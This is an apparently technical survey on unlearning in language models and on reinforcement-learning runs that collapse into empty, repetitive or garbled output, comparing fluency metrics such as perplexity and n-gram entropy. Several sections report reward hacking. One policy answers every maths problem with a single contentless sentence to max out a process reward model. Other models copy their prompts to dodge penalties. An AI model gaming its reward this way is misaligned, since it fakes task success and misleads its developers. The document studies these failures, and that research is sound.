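In the published version, Zhang and colleagues report gains over earlier methods of up to 17.4 points in forgetting and 16.3 in the naturalness of answers (the average of the judge's three ratings). They used 12% of the forget data and 8% as much boundary data. No single model achieved both gains. The model trained with GRPO wrote the most natural answers, while the one trained with Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, forgot the most, but its score on neighbouring facts fell to 64.2.

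The warm start was essential here too. Without it, the forget score fell only from 76.9 to 71.4, much like the stalled runs in the four-reward study. Using a system prompt during sampling that told the model to forget the person worked better, but the score was still 44.2.

### Counting the gibberish

An average readability score can't distinguish a few ruined answers from a slight decline in all of them. Lu and colleagues instead measured the share of answers that were gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU, used several methods to make it unlearn 10% of that data, and then gave it prompts about the forgotten data. In the table, overlap is the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduces. The aim is to match the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors.

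| Method | Gibberish | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% | 0.381 | 0.917 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| SCRUB | 45.3% | 0.268 | 0.302 |
| NPO | 23.6% | 0.286 | 0.318 |
| SCRN | 10.8% | 0.292 | 0.270 |
| DareU | 4.1% | 0.407 | 0.797 |
| Gradient ascent + retain term | 0% | 0.419 | 0.601 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0% | 0.028 | 0.804 |

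SCRUB alternates between updates for forgetting and updates for retention, and its results varied greatly between runs. SCRN is more elaborate and also uses information about the curvature of the loss. DareU is Lu and colleagues' own method.

The retrained model still reproduces 38% of the wording of answers it has never seen, mostly, I would guess, because answers tend to repeat the question. The gradient ascent model reproduces 0%. Lu and colleagues argue that the objective is fundamentally mistaken. A model that never saw the forbidden text still gives some of it a fairly high probability, so pushing every probability as low as possible lowers some of them too far.

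The gibberish differed by method. Gradient ascent produced the same token over and over. SCRUB produced fragments, with capital letters scattered among commas and full stops. NPO's typical failure was an answer about civil engineering that began readably and then repeated a sentence about discipline. In DareU's example, the model listed books by a geologist under nearly identical titles, most of them about "Karachi Karst".

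DareU uses reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess whose data a text came from, and the reward rises as the model's answer looks less like the work of the owner who asked for removal. This is a kind of disclosure penalty, and the study provides one of the few measured gibberish rates for this sort of reinforcement learning. About 16 of 400 answers (4%) were gibberish. If the published example is typical, they were repetitive lists, not strings of symbols.

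One reason for the low rate may be that the classifier doesn't give nonsense the highest reward. For one TOFU question, Lu and colleagues compared the original answer, the retrained model's answer (which named a made-up book) and the word "keen" repeated. The classifier's scores were 0.9998, 0.0061 and 0.28, where a lower score earns more reward. The classifier must divide its probability among owners, so it can't give zero to all of them, and text with no clues gets an intermediate score. Under the loss used in gradient ascent, the repeated "keen" scored best of the three. A single question can't establish how reliable this ordering is, and DareU also had a KL term on retained data, which may explain much of the low rate.

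Adding a retain term to gradient ascent eliminated gibberish here but made readability worse in the RULE comparison. TOFU's retained and forgotten answers share one style, so training on the retained ones may teach the model more directly what a reply about a forgotten author should look like.

### Local damage and general damage

Unlearning can damage a model's writing about one person or its writing in general. In the RULE experiments, the damage was mainly confined to the forgotten subjects. Gradient ascent lowered readability on forget prompts from 94.0 to 45.8, but general reasoning fell only from 41.0 to 40.4 and factual knowledge from 53.7 to 49.6. RWKU's fluency score rose slightly because it covers ordinary instructions, which the model could still answer in readable prose.

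On TOFU, gradient ascent reduced overlap with retained answers from 0.901 to 0.001 and the score on a separate test set to zero. These results probably differ from those in the RULE comparison because gradient ascent was applied more strongly on TOFU. In the RULE comparison, it lowered the forget score by 8.5 points from 76.9, whereas on TOFU it left nothing of the material to be forgotten. TOFU's questions are also similar to one another, so the model has little basis for treating some differently from others.

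Yao and colleagues saw both outcomes in two different models. After about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent alone, OPT-1.3B also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it kept repeating the label "Answer:".

Their full method added a KL term on ordinary prompts. They tested it on Llama-2-7B, which they had first fine-tuned to recite the first Harry Potter book. The share of prompts that drew out recognisable passages fell from 81% to 0%. The completions were mostly one repeated character, and the share of distinct tokens in them fell from 0.667 to 0.007. On passages from other books, the score from a separate reward model barely changed, from −4.657 to −4.664. A model can therefore collapse on one subject and still write normally on others, provided that training includes prompts on other subjects.

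The ordinary prompts have to resemble the forbidden ones. Yao and colleagues found that if the forget data consists of questions and answers while the ordinary data is book text, the model can learn to tell them apart by format alone. It would then answer any question with nonsense but still appear normal on a test that uses passages from books.

RULE weakens knowledge related to what it removes. A model trained to forget Stephen King, for example, will know less about his contemporaries. With GRPO, RULE lost 13.9 points on neighbouring facts, compared with 7.8 for gradient ascent and 12.5 for NPO. But it also forgot far more of the target material, so it lost the least neighbouring knowledge of the three per point of forgetting.

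### How the damage spreads

A language model doesn't store what it knows about Bruce Lee in a separate place. The same weights help to produce many other texts, so an update aimed at one answer changes the rest. Let *g*_f be the gradient of the forbidden text's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise it fastest, and let *g*_r be the same for a text worth keeping. A gradient ascent step of size η moves the weights by −η*g*_f, and the log-probability of the text worth keeping changes by about

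−η (*g*_r · *g*_f).

If the model uses its weights in similar ways for the two texts, the product is positive and both become less likely. If the texts have little in common, the product is close to zero and the second text is nearly unaffected. This explains why damage tends to be worst on text similar to the target, and why a long run can harm the model on all text, since almost all texts share grammar and common words.

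*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) points out that conventional methods suppress common words in a document, such as pronouns and prepositions, along with its secrets. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on unrelated Wikipedia text. For tokens that appear in TOFU's forget data, an NPO-trained model gave probabilities 0.12 lower on average than a model that had never seen that data, and many fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A model trained to forget that John Doe is a carpenter may therefore struggle to use the word "carpenter" in any context.

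Several methods change the direction of the update. *GRU* (Wang et al., 2025) constrains it to do less harm to unrelated answers. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng et al.) adds a projection step to protect retained examples that are close in meaning to the forgotten ones. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that reshaping the gradients matters more than rebalancing the losses for forgetting and retaining. I think that is a little too strong as a general rule, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues improved both forgetting and usefulness on TOFU just by giving the retain term more weight, up to a point.

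The choice of prompts can also spread the damage to other topics. If every training prompt concerns the person to forget, then "refuse questions about this person", "refuse questions about people" and "refuse everything" all fit the training data equally well. Training doesn't favour the narrow rule, and a broad one may be easier to learn. Boundary prompts exclude the broad rules, because a model that follows a broad rule loses reward by refusing prompts it should answer.

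Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing RULE's boundary prompts with questions about another person from the forget data. The score for neighbouring facts fell to 23.6, compared with 73.7 under the full method and 87.6 in the original model. The forget score improved to 19.9, so that measure alone would not have shown the damage.

The paper attributes the drop to universal refusal, but its naturalness scores suggest a worse problem. The score for answers to forget prompts fell to 25.4, whereas the full method, which refuses those same prompts, scored 89.1. If the judge rates fluent refusals that highly, many of the answers in the lower-scoring set can't have been fluent refusals.

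It is also unclear whether training rewarded refusals or answers on the substitute prompts. Zhang and colleagues call them "unrelated rejection targets" in one place and material that the model should retain in another. If training rewarded refusals, no prompt in the run rewarded answering, and the collapse is easy to explain. If it rewarded answers, the collapse is more surprising, since questions about another famous person are fairly similar to boundary prompts.

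Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up paper, *Replay What Matters*, that easy prompts soon stop providing a useful training signal, while the model keeps giving poor answers even to good prompts near the boundary.

### Is nonsense an acceptable answer?

Yao and colleagues accepted nonsensical output, writing that for harmful prompts "generating nonsensical but non-harmful answers is what we expect". They reasoned that they had only examples of bad answers, so nothing in the training data showed what a good one would look like. They argued that a developer who couldn't pay people to write good answers should stop the harmful ones first, since a single bad answer can lose a user's trust. They also thought it better for a model to give no answer than a false one.

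Zhang, Lin and colleagues allowed that repetitive answers, or "I don't know" in reply to everything, might be tolerable if the only aim is to block certain content. But such answers fail if the model is meant to behave as though it had never seen the data, because a model that had never seen it would write an ordinary sentence.

In the RULE paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that abnormal answers are a security risk because an attacker who sees where a model starts to produce nonsense can tell that information was removed and which topics to probe. Scholten and colleagues found a related leak in NPO. They turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice form and picked the option to which the model assigned the lowest probability. When that probability was very low, the option was often the correct answer, because training had lowered its probability so far that it stood out.

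The objection also applies to RULE, which explicitly rewards naming the subject in a refusal. A refusal that names Stephen King reveals the removal even more plainly than gibberish does. Lu and colleagues raise the same objection to fixed refusals in general, because they would show which data owners had asked for removal. By this reasoning, a plausible invention such as the retrained model's made-up book title would be preferable, but Yao and colleagues wanted to avoid that kind of answer.

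I don't think one kind of answer suits every use. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison reveals nothing, because everyone expects the refusal, and a clear refusal is more useful than whitespace. Yao and colleagues' cost argument is also weaker now, because RULE's warm start needed only template refusals for about 6% of the forget data. The choice is harder for private individuals, because a refusal or gibberish may reveal that the person asked to have their data removed, while an invented answer may spread falsehoods about them.

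Scholten and colleagues cause a collapse on purpose, with a method called Partial Model Collapse. It samples several answers to each forget question and gives each a reward of 1 minus its word overlap with the original model's answer. It then picks an answer, favouring those with high rewards, fine-tunes the model on it and repeats the process, alongside ordinary training on retain prompts. The range of answers to forget prompts collapses, which they distinguish from a loss of overall ability.

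In Scholten and colleagues' method, a row of dots would earn the full reward. The trained models' answers fell into three broad groups: invented facts, gibberish, and generic statements that the information wasn't available. Scholten and colleagues don't report how often each occurred, and they suggest that a future reward could penalise gibberish. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that gibberish can arise when a method reinforces a model's own answers without directly lowering the probability of any forbidden text.

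With Partial Model Collapse, the most revealing of 100 sampled answers leaked much less than under most earlier methods. Training on "I don't know" also held up under sampling, but it failed when Scholten and colleagues forced the answer to begin with "The answer is:", because the model still had the knowledge. Partial Model Collapse resisted that attack too. The models became considerably less useful at the moment of collapse but quickly recovered, and their scores on broad tests such as MMLU had hardly changed by the end.

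## Reports from training runs: shrinking and empty answers under other penalties

No published reinforcement learning run with a disclosure penalty has yet produced a blank answer, but runs with other penalties have produced nearly blank ones. A model can often avoid faulty reasoning, foreign words or repetition the same way it avoids leaks, by writing less.

### One safe sentence

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used one as the only reward to train a small model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. This reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first error in a solution, so they scored each solution by its lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0, the maximum, and accuracy fell to zero. The small model answered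 every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The scoring rule makes this the safest answer, because an extra step can lower a solution's lowest score but can never raise it, and a sentence with no mathematical claim contains nothing to mark wrong. Penalizing a list of forbidden phrases also makes shorter answers safer, because extra text can add a forbidden phrase but can't remove one.

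The fall in accuracy was small in absolute terms, because the model could hardly solve these problems anyway. When Tiwari and colleagues trained it with a different reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Training therefore had few good solutions to reinforce over an empty opening.

The Skywork model estimates how likely a solution is to succeed, and training with it produced elaborate but flawed solutions that scored above 0.8. The trained model didn't learn to do mathematics under either reward, but it learned to output almost nothing only under the reward for avoiding errors. The two reward models differ in size and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what each one rewards.

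An earlier test had made the Qwen reward model look robust. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With the best 100-token string they found, the solutions scored 0.437, down from 0.658 with no added text. But this attack could only add text, whereas the trained policy got full marks by leaving the solution out. A developer who tests a leak detector only on disguised leaks could miss the same weakness.

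### A footnote about foreign words

Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, wanted to stop multilingual models from switching to the wrong language, as when Llama-3.1-8B put Ukrainian words into a Korean answer. As a comparison, they ran GRPO with a reward of +1 for a response with no wrong-language words and −1 for a response with any. Responses got steadily shorter during training. Choo and colleagues considered the runs too unstable to include in their results and described them only in a footnote, without giving lengths.

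This reward is the closest match to PURGE's. The two differ only in what they forbid, since GRPO's normalisation turns rewards of +1 and −1 into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. The footnote supports the argument that every extra token adds risk, but it contains no information on how short the answers became or whether they stayed useful.

It also shows why nobody can say how common this failure is. Researchers often leave failed runs out of their papers, most without a footnote, while papers about collapse focus on runs that collapsed. Cases like these can show that the failure happens and how it begins, but not how often it happens.

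### Penalties that pile up

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. Posts received a higher reward if they resembled earlier posts with many likes, replies and reposts. The report is informal, but it lists the rewards for sample groups of eight posts. The averages and standard deviations below are calculated from those rewards.

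| Training steps | Posts in the group | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80 | Varied | 0.36 | 0.072 |
| 80–100 | Similar | 0.36 | 0.013 |
| After 100 | Identical: article title and link | No figure | 0 |

As the posts became more alike, the average reward didn't change but the spread fell by more than 80%, so a developer who watched only the average would have had no warning.

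The model probably settled on identical posts because a bare title and link reliably avoided the penalties, and it then stayed there because identical posts tie and so produce no gradient. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model settled there because the optimiser treats the lack of a gradient as safe, but a zero gradient can't move a model towards any output.

Krishnan and Evans then added a penalty for similar posts within a group. This stopped the identical titles, but the model began to repeat itself within a post, as in "-SpaceX -SpaceX -SpaceX". They next added penalties for repeated phrases and patterns. Copying the prompt and giving empty responses were already penalized, but the model began to copy its prompt anyway, and later its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each request).

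The problem was the size of the combined penalty. Krishnan and Evans give the maximum as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another, while a good post typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose an original post earns 0.4 for its content but triggers 0.85 in penalties one time in four. Its average reward is about 0.19, so copying text that reliably earns 0.2 is the better choice. Krishnan and Evans report that cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance between rewards and penalties.

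The 0.2 penalty for an empty response didn't make the model write anything worthwhile. Huang and colleagues' query rewriter similarly produced near-empty text after they added a rule against empty text. A developer who adds penalties for refusal, repetition and excessive length to a disclosure penalty could create a similar combination of penalties. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because Krishnan and Evans used a very small model and didn't test the penalties separately.

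In another experiment from the same project, Krishnan and Evans trained a second model to create situations in which the first did much worse than it could have. This adversary often wrote repeated punctuation or nonsense.

### Penalties on length

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that encourage shorter reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers. In all three runs below, correct answers earned a bonus for being short. Two runs had no length term for wrong answers and differed only in their random starting conditions. The third had a length term for wrong answers, with a weight of 0.01. Each cell gives accuracy on a 500-problem test, then the average number of tokens.

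| Step | No length term for wrong answers, run 1 | No length term for wrong answers, run 2 | Length term of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 |

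By step 400, answers in the two runs that later collapsed were about half their original length, but accuracy had fallen by only one point. Run 1 reached a similar length without collapsing, at 2,571 tokens and 87.8% accuracy after 1,000 steps. Short answers alone were therefore not a sign of collapse, but the runs that collapsed had shortened theirs more than twice as fast.

In the study, all eight methods that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the other six. This is the closest figure to a collapse rate in this literature, but it is based on one small model and very few repeated runs. "Collapse" here means that the models' reasoning became too short to solve the problems, though even the worst models still wrote hundreds of tokens.

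Lee and colleagues' explanation of the collapse conflicts with their printed formula. For wrong answers, the formula subtracts β(1 − ℓ/*L*), where ℓ is the answer's length, *L* is the maximum length and β is the weight. This penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, so it should encourage longer answers. Their analysis instead assumes a reward of −βℓ, which penalizes long answers more. If they used the printed formula in training, the bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause of the collapse, especially since run 2 collapsed with that bonus alone.

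In a group of *G* answers, GRPO's normalisation limits every advantage to at most √(*G* − 1), which is about 3.9 for a group of 16. Their further claim that the advantage grows without limit when every answer in a group is wrong and the lengths are nearly equal is therefore wrong. Tiny differences in length can still produce large advantages, as can tiny differences in a refusal classifier's output. This matters for disclosure penalties because many groups consist entirely of leaks or entirely of clean answers. If the reward also contains even a tiny preference for short text, training reinforces answers in those groups based on length alone.

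*DLER* (2025) reports that a simple cutoff can shorten answers further than the developer intended. Answers over 4,000 tokens got no reward. Early in training, all 16 answers to about half the prompts got zero, so the model learned mainly from easy problems it could already solve briefly. Average length settled near 2,000 tokens. A disclosure penalty could select prompts in a similar way. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question on which every answer leaks, so it would learn first from questions it already tends to dodge.

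### Shrinking without a penalty

Answers can also shrink when nothing penalises length or errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model trained repeatedly on one hard geometry problem. The model sometimes wrote the correct answer, 40, with no working, and GRPO reinforced this shortcut because the reward checked only the final answer.

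Average answer length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 over 58 steps, mostly within the first 20. Accuracy on other tests fell later, including from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Because length fell first, the paper recommends monitoring it as an early sign of trouble. That order is useful evidence, but the paper chose this training problem as an example of harmful data, and some other hard problems improved the model.

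In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened answers almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward without showing any reasoning. Under the paper's own reward without a length penalty, answers grew until training became unstable. Falling length is a reason to read some outputs, but it doesn't identify the cause. A one-word answer may be correct, though that is much less likely when a user has asked for an explanation.

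### When text turns to noise

All these models settled on short or safe outputs. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a model that instead loses the ability to write coherent text. They trained search agents, which answer a question by sending several queries to a search engine and reading the results. The reward measured how well the final answer matched the correct one.

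Under standard GRPO, the agents' outputs first turned into a jumble of unrelated words, code fragments and symbols from several writing systems. Later they only repeated a formatting tag or the symbol software displays for an unreadable character. Wu and colleagues count a run as collapsed when its reward stays below 80% of its peak for five steps in a row. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 58 of 205, Llama-3.2-3B at step 40 of 205 and Qwen2.5-3B at step 292 of 410.

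They attribute this to negative updates outweighing positive ones for almost the whole run. Like gradient ascent, a negative update doesn't specify a replacement for the text it suppresses. If the agent writes three sensible queries and then gives a wrong answer, GRPO lowers the probability of the queries as well as the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, Wu and colleagues estimate that about 44% of the intermediate steps that training penalised were probably correct. Coherent text therefore kept losing probability, and there were too few successful examples to offset the loss.

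GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so the imbalance must come from how training spreads them over the text. Failed attempts probably contain more tokens or search rounds, and each token or round adds its own negative update.

Two measurements, perplexity and entropy, showed the change. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is for the model. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose sharply as the agents' language broke down. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it is nearly certain of the next one. It rose at first and then fell as the jumbled text turned into repetition, so the fall did not indicate a recovery.

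The update rule for gradient ascent helps explain both stages. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A negative update on the first token lowers its score by 0.4 units and raises the second's by 0.3, which flattens the distribution. A negative update on the third raises the first's score by 0.6 and the second's by 0.3, which puts the most likely token further ahead. So negative updates on likely tokens can produce noise. Once the model is writing noise, it samples many unlikely tokens, and negative updates on those can concentrate probability on whichever token is slightly ahead.

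An agent can produce a substantial amount of gibberish with little effect on its task score. Wu and colleagues tested a partial fix that left 6.7% of outputs with a perplexity above 50, and they found that such outputs were almost always nonsense. The agent's average score was 56.3 out of 100. Their full method, which balances positive and negative updates, removed all of these outputs but raised the score only to 56.7.

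### Telling the two routes apart

A policy can thus collapse by settling on a short, safe output or by spreading its probability until the text becomes noise. Developers need to watch different signals for each. The entropy and perplexity entries in the middle column are inferences: a model that always writes the same sentence is nearly certain of every token.

| Signal | Short safe output | Noise |
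|---|---|---|
| Reward | Stays level or rises | Falls in search agents |
| Spread of rewards in a group | Shrinks towards zero | No data |
| Length | Usually falls | No data |
| Entropy | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Perplexity | Stays low | Rises sharply |

Reward would be a less reliable sign of language collapse under a disclosure penalty. Search agents lost reward when their text broke down, because a garbled answer is wrong. But a garbled answer also reveals nothing, so the reward under a disclosure penalty could keep rising while the language deteriorated.

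A KL penalty should help prevent noise, since noise is very improbable under the reference model. An early accident illustrates this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages in styles that people preferred. They asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

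In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, which labellers had been told to rate very low. Ziegler and colleagues would normally expect a reversed reward to produce gibberish, but the text stayed fluent because the same error also flipped the KL term. Presumably the two reversals cancelled out for that term, so it still penalised unnatural text. They noticed the error only after training had finished. A fluency check would not have caught the problem, which was in the content of the text.

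Wu and colleagues had less success with a KL penalty. They left it out of their main runs and report that adding it to standard GRPO did not prevent collapse. They don't give its strength, so it may have been too weak. The tasks were also very different. Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote 24 tokens at a time, while a search agent could write up to 1,024 in each turn and had to read retrieved documents between turns.

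It is unclear whether a disclosure penalty would lead a model to produce noise in this way. The negative updates would have to outweigh the positive ones, which could happen if clean answers are much shorter than leaks. In a group of eight with seven leaking answers of 100 tokens each and one clean answer of 20, the negative updates outweigh the positive ones by five to one if every token has equal weight, as in DAPO. Under GRPO's original length normalisation, the two totals would be equal.

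## How well fluency measures detect empty and meaningless text

Under a disclosure penalty, the reward can keep rising while a model's output becomes empty or meaningless, so developers need a separate measure of language quality. They can add it to the reward or use it to test the model after training. The six common measures below differ in how they score five outputs that a model trained to forget Bruce Lee might give: an empty string, a row of dots, a string of random words, policy boilerplate, and a useful answer about martial arts in general.

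### Total log-probability

The simplest measure is total log-probability, which needs only a language model, usually the original model, to score the output. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that this model gives to each token, including the token that ends the text. Each extra token adds a negative number, so a long answer tends to score worse than a short one of the same quality.

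Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, describes a machine translation model that was given a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The model's most probable translation, with a log-probability of −7.91, was the empty string, which contains only the end token. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", scored −9.60. If these are natural logarithms, the empty string was about five times as probable.

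The most probable translation was empty for 57.7% of the sentences in that test. For LLaMA-7B, the most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of instructions, even though the model gave the empty string an average probability of only about 1 in 9,000. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, but the explanation doesn't depend on a model's age or size. Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem. Suppose some share of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs in place of a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable one only when that share exceeds a third. A share of about 8 in 10³⁰ is enough for a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts.

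Stock refusals have the same advantage. Yoshida points out that a refusal might be a chat model's most probable output even if the model estimates only a 1% chance that it should refuse, because refusals vary so little in wording.

When the empty string is banned, another uninformative output can become the most probable. When Yoshida blocked it, LLaMA's most probable output was the LaTeX fragment "\end{code}" for 17.2% of instructions. Alpaca's most probable answer to 46 of the 1,000 instructions was a tag meaning "no output", which appeared only 28 times in its 52,000 training examples. Comparing outputs of equal length worked better, at least in translation. Yoshida took ten random sentences whose most probable translation was empty and searched for the most probable translation of exactly 12 tokens for each. Eight of the ten results were grammatical.

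Rewarding total log-probability differs from adding a KL penalty, although both use the original model's probabilities. A policy gets the highest total log-probability on average by always writing the most probable output, which is often empty text. A KL penalty also discourages the policy from concentrating its probability on a few outputs, so with no other reward the best policy is an exact copy of the original model.

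### Perplexity

Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens. For an output of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)),

and lower is better. In the headline example, the 12-token translation has a perplexity of about 2.2 and the empty string about 2,700, so the ranking reverses. This works only if the average includes the end token. Without it, an empty string has nothing to average and its perplexity is undefined. An evaluation script that skips undefined values would then drop the worst outputs from the results.

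Averaging per token creates a new weakness, because long repetitive text scores extremely well. Yoshida notes that once a text has repeated "hello" 500 times, another "hello" is very probable. Suppose the first dot in a string of dots has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the next nine have 50% each, any after that have 99% each, and the end token has 1%. Ten dots then have a perplexity of about 6, and a hundred dots about 1.2, which is lower than for almost any real prose. Yoshida and colleagues cite Holtzman and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that GPT-2 produces degenerate text when software searches for highly probable continuations.

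Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. A policy that has learned to write only dots would give its own output a nearly perfect perplexity, while a fixed copy of the original model would assign low probability to at least the first few dots.

Perplexity is better at catching noise. Wu and colleagues found that, among the search agents that lapsed into jumbled text, outputs with a perplexity above 50 were almost always nonsense. But no threshold suits every model. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced toxic language by shifting some of a model's internal activations as it wrote. They measured perplexity and had GPT-4o-mini grade each output from 0 (gibberish) to 2 (fluent). The table shows some of their results on one dataset.

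| Model and steering | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, none | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, strong | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, strongest | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Vicuna-7B, strong | 0.325 | 20.9 | 1.58 |
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B, strongest | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Toxicity came close to zero only when much of the text had turned to gibberish. No reward was involved, but a toxicity score, like a disclosure penalty, fails to catch gibberish, since gibberish contains no insults. At a perplexity of about 21, Vicuna still wrote fairly fluently while LLaMA did not. This may be partly because each model scored its own text. Even within one model, text with nearly the same perplexity can get different fluency grades from the judge. On another dataset, two ways of steering Mistral-7B gave perplexities of 10.9 and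 10.8, but fluency grades of 1.04 and 1.49.

### N-gram entropy and RWKU's fluency score

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. N-gram entropy measures how varied these runs are within a text:

*H* = −Σ *f*(*k*) log₂ *f*(*k*),

where *f*(*k*) is the share of the text's n-grams that are n-gram *k*. *RWKU* defines fluency as a weighted average of the entropies for pairs and triples of words. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), which uses the same kind of score to test edited models, gives triples twice the weight of pairs. With that ratio, the score is (*H*₂ + 2*H*₃)/3. The next table applies this formula to some made-up texts.

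| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 dots | 0 |
| A sentence of 10 different words, repeated 10 times | 3.3 |
| One fluent 15-word refusal, with no repeated pair | 3.7 |
| 100 different words in random order | 6.6 |
| 200 words of prose, with no repeated pair | 7.6 |

The score does detect repetition. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tests several methods of planting the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. One method made GPT-2 XL write "medicine medicine medicine". Papers often multiply the score by 100, and that method's average across all edits was 586.6, compared with 626.6 for the unedited model. A variant of the method scored 383.0.

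Random words get the highest possible score for their length because no word pair repeats. Good prose scores slightly lower because it reuses pairs such as "of the". *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) interprets a higher score as more informative and diverse text. This is reasonable when comparing good prose with repetitive text, but it wrongly ranks word salad above good prose.

The score can also miss smaller losses of quality. Two of the editing methods scored 621.9 and 621.4, but 15 volunteers who compared their outputs found the first method's text somewhat less fluent.

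RWKU's results show that the fluency score can diverge widely from quality. Llama-3-8B scored 705.8 before unlearning. Training it to prefer invented facts about a person raised its fluency to 725.9, the highest in the comparison, while its factuality score fell from 53.5 to 25.8. Training it to say that it didn't know lowered its fluency to 588.1, while its factuality score rose to 59.3.

Shorter answers may explain much of that drop in fluency. A text of *n* words has only *n* − 1 pairs of adjacent words, so its pair entropy can't exceed log₂(*n* − 1), however well it reads. The lowest score in the four-reward study by Balbastre and colleagues was 3.72, for the 0.5B model trained to refuse. A model that answered every ordinary instruction with the same fluent 15-word refusal would score almost the same. The low score is therefore weak evidence of broken language, because a refusal habit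 that spread to ordinary questions would explain it equally well. Length may also explain why the rubric-trained models scored highest, since they wrote longer answers than the models trained on word matching or refusal.

The fluency scores for PURGE, 133.58 before training and 140.90 after, may be the same measure expressed as a power of 2. RWKU gives the original Phi-3-Mini a score of 705.8, or 7.058 bits, and 2 to the power of 7.058 is about 133. If the scores are related this way, the reported 5.48% rise in fluency was a change of less than 0.08 bits.

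The measure remains in use, even though it excludes answers about the forgotten person. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) calls it a "fluency proxy", which is more accurate than "fluency".

### Classifiers and graders

A gibberish classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to separate meaningful text from nonsense. It should recognise random words if its training data included something similar, but it may be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of nonsense. *GenBreak* (2025) reports that a common gibberish classifier missed abuse of punctuation until a separate rule for it was added.

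A grammar-acceptability classifier learns from sentences that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It should reject random words, but it may accept a sentence that is grammatical and makes no sense, such as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Its score for a row of dots is hard to predict from its training, because the dots don't form a sentence.

Both kinds of classifier return a score even for an empty string. The score depends on how the classifier processes blank input, so a developer should check it before using the classifier in a reward.

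A language model can also grade readability directly. Zhang and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5. The example for 5 is a clear sentence about Stephen King's first novel, the example for 3 is a string of broken fragments that name it, and the example for 1 is the meaningless repetition "GuidIdGuidIdGuidId...". The example for 5 leaks information, which is fine because the scale only covers readability. Neither this scale nor Wang and colleagues' three-point scale mentions empty answers, so a judge might give one the lowest grade or might not penalize it at all.

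LLM judges also rate fluency differently from people. In the toxicity study, two annotators rated 60 of LLaMA-3-8B's outputs on a similar scale, giving the unsteered model an average of 1.89 and the steered model 1.79. GPT-4o-mini's averages across the same three datasets were about 1.46 for both models. The human sample was small, but it suggests that GPT-4o-mini scored more harshly and did not detect a slight loss of fluency.

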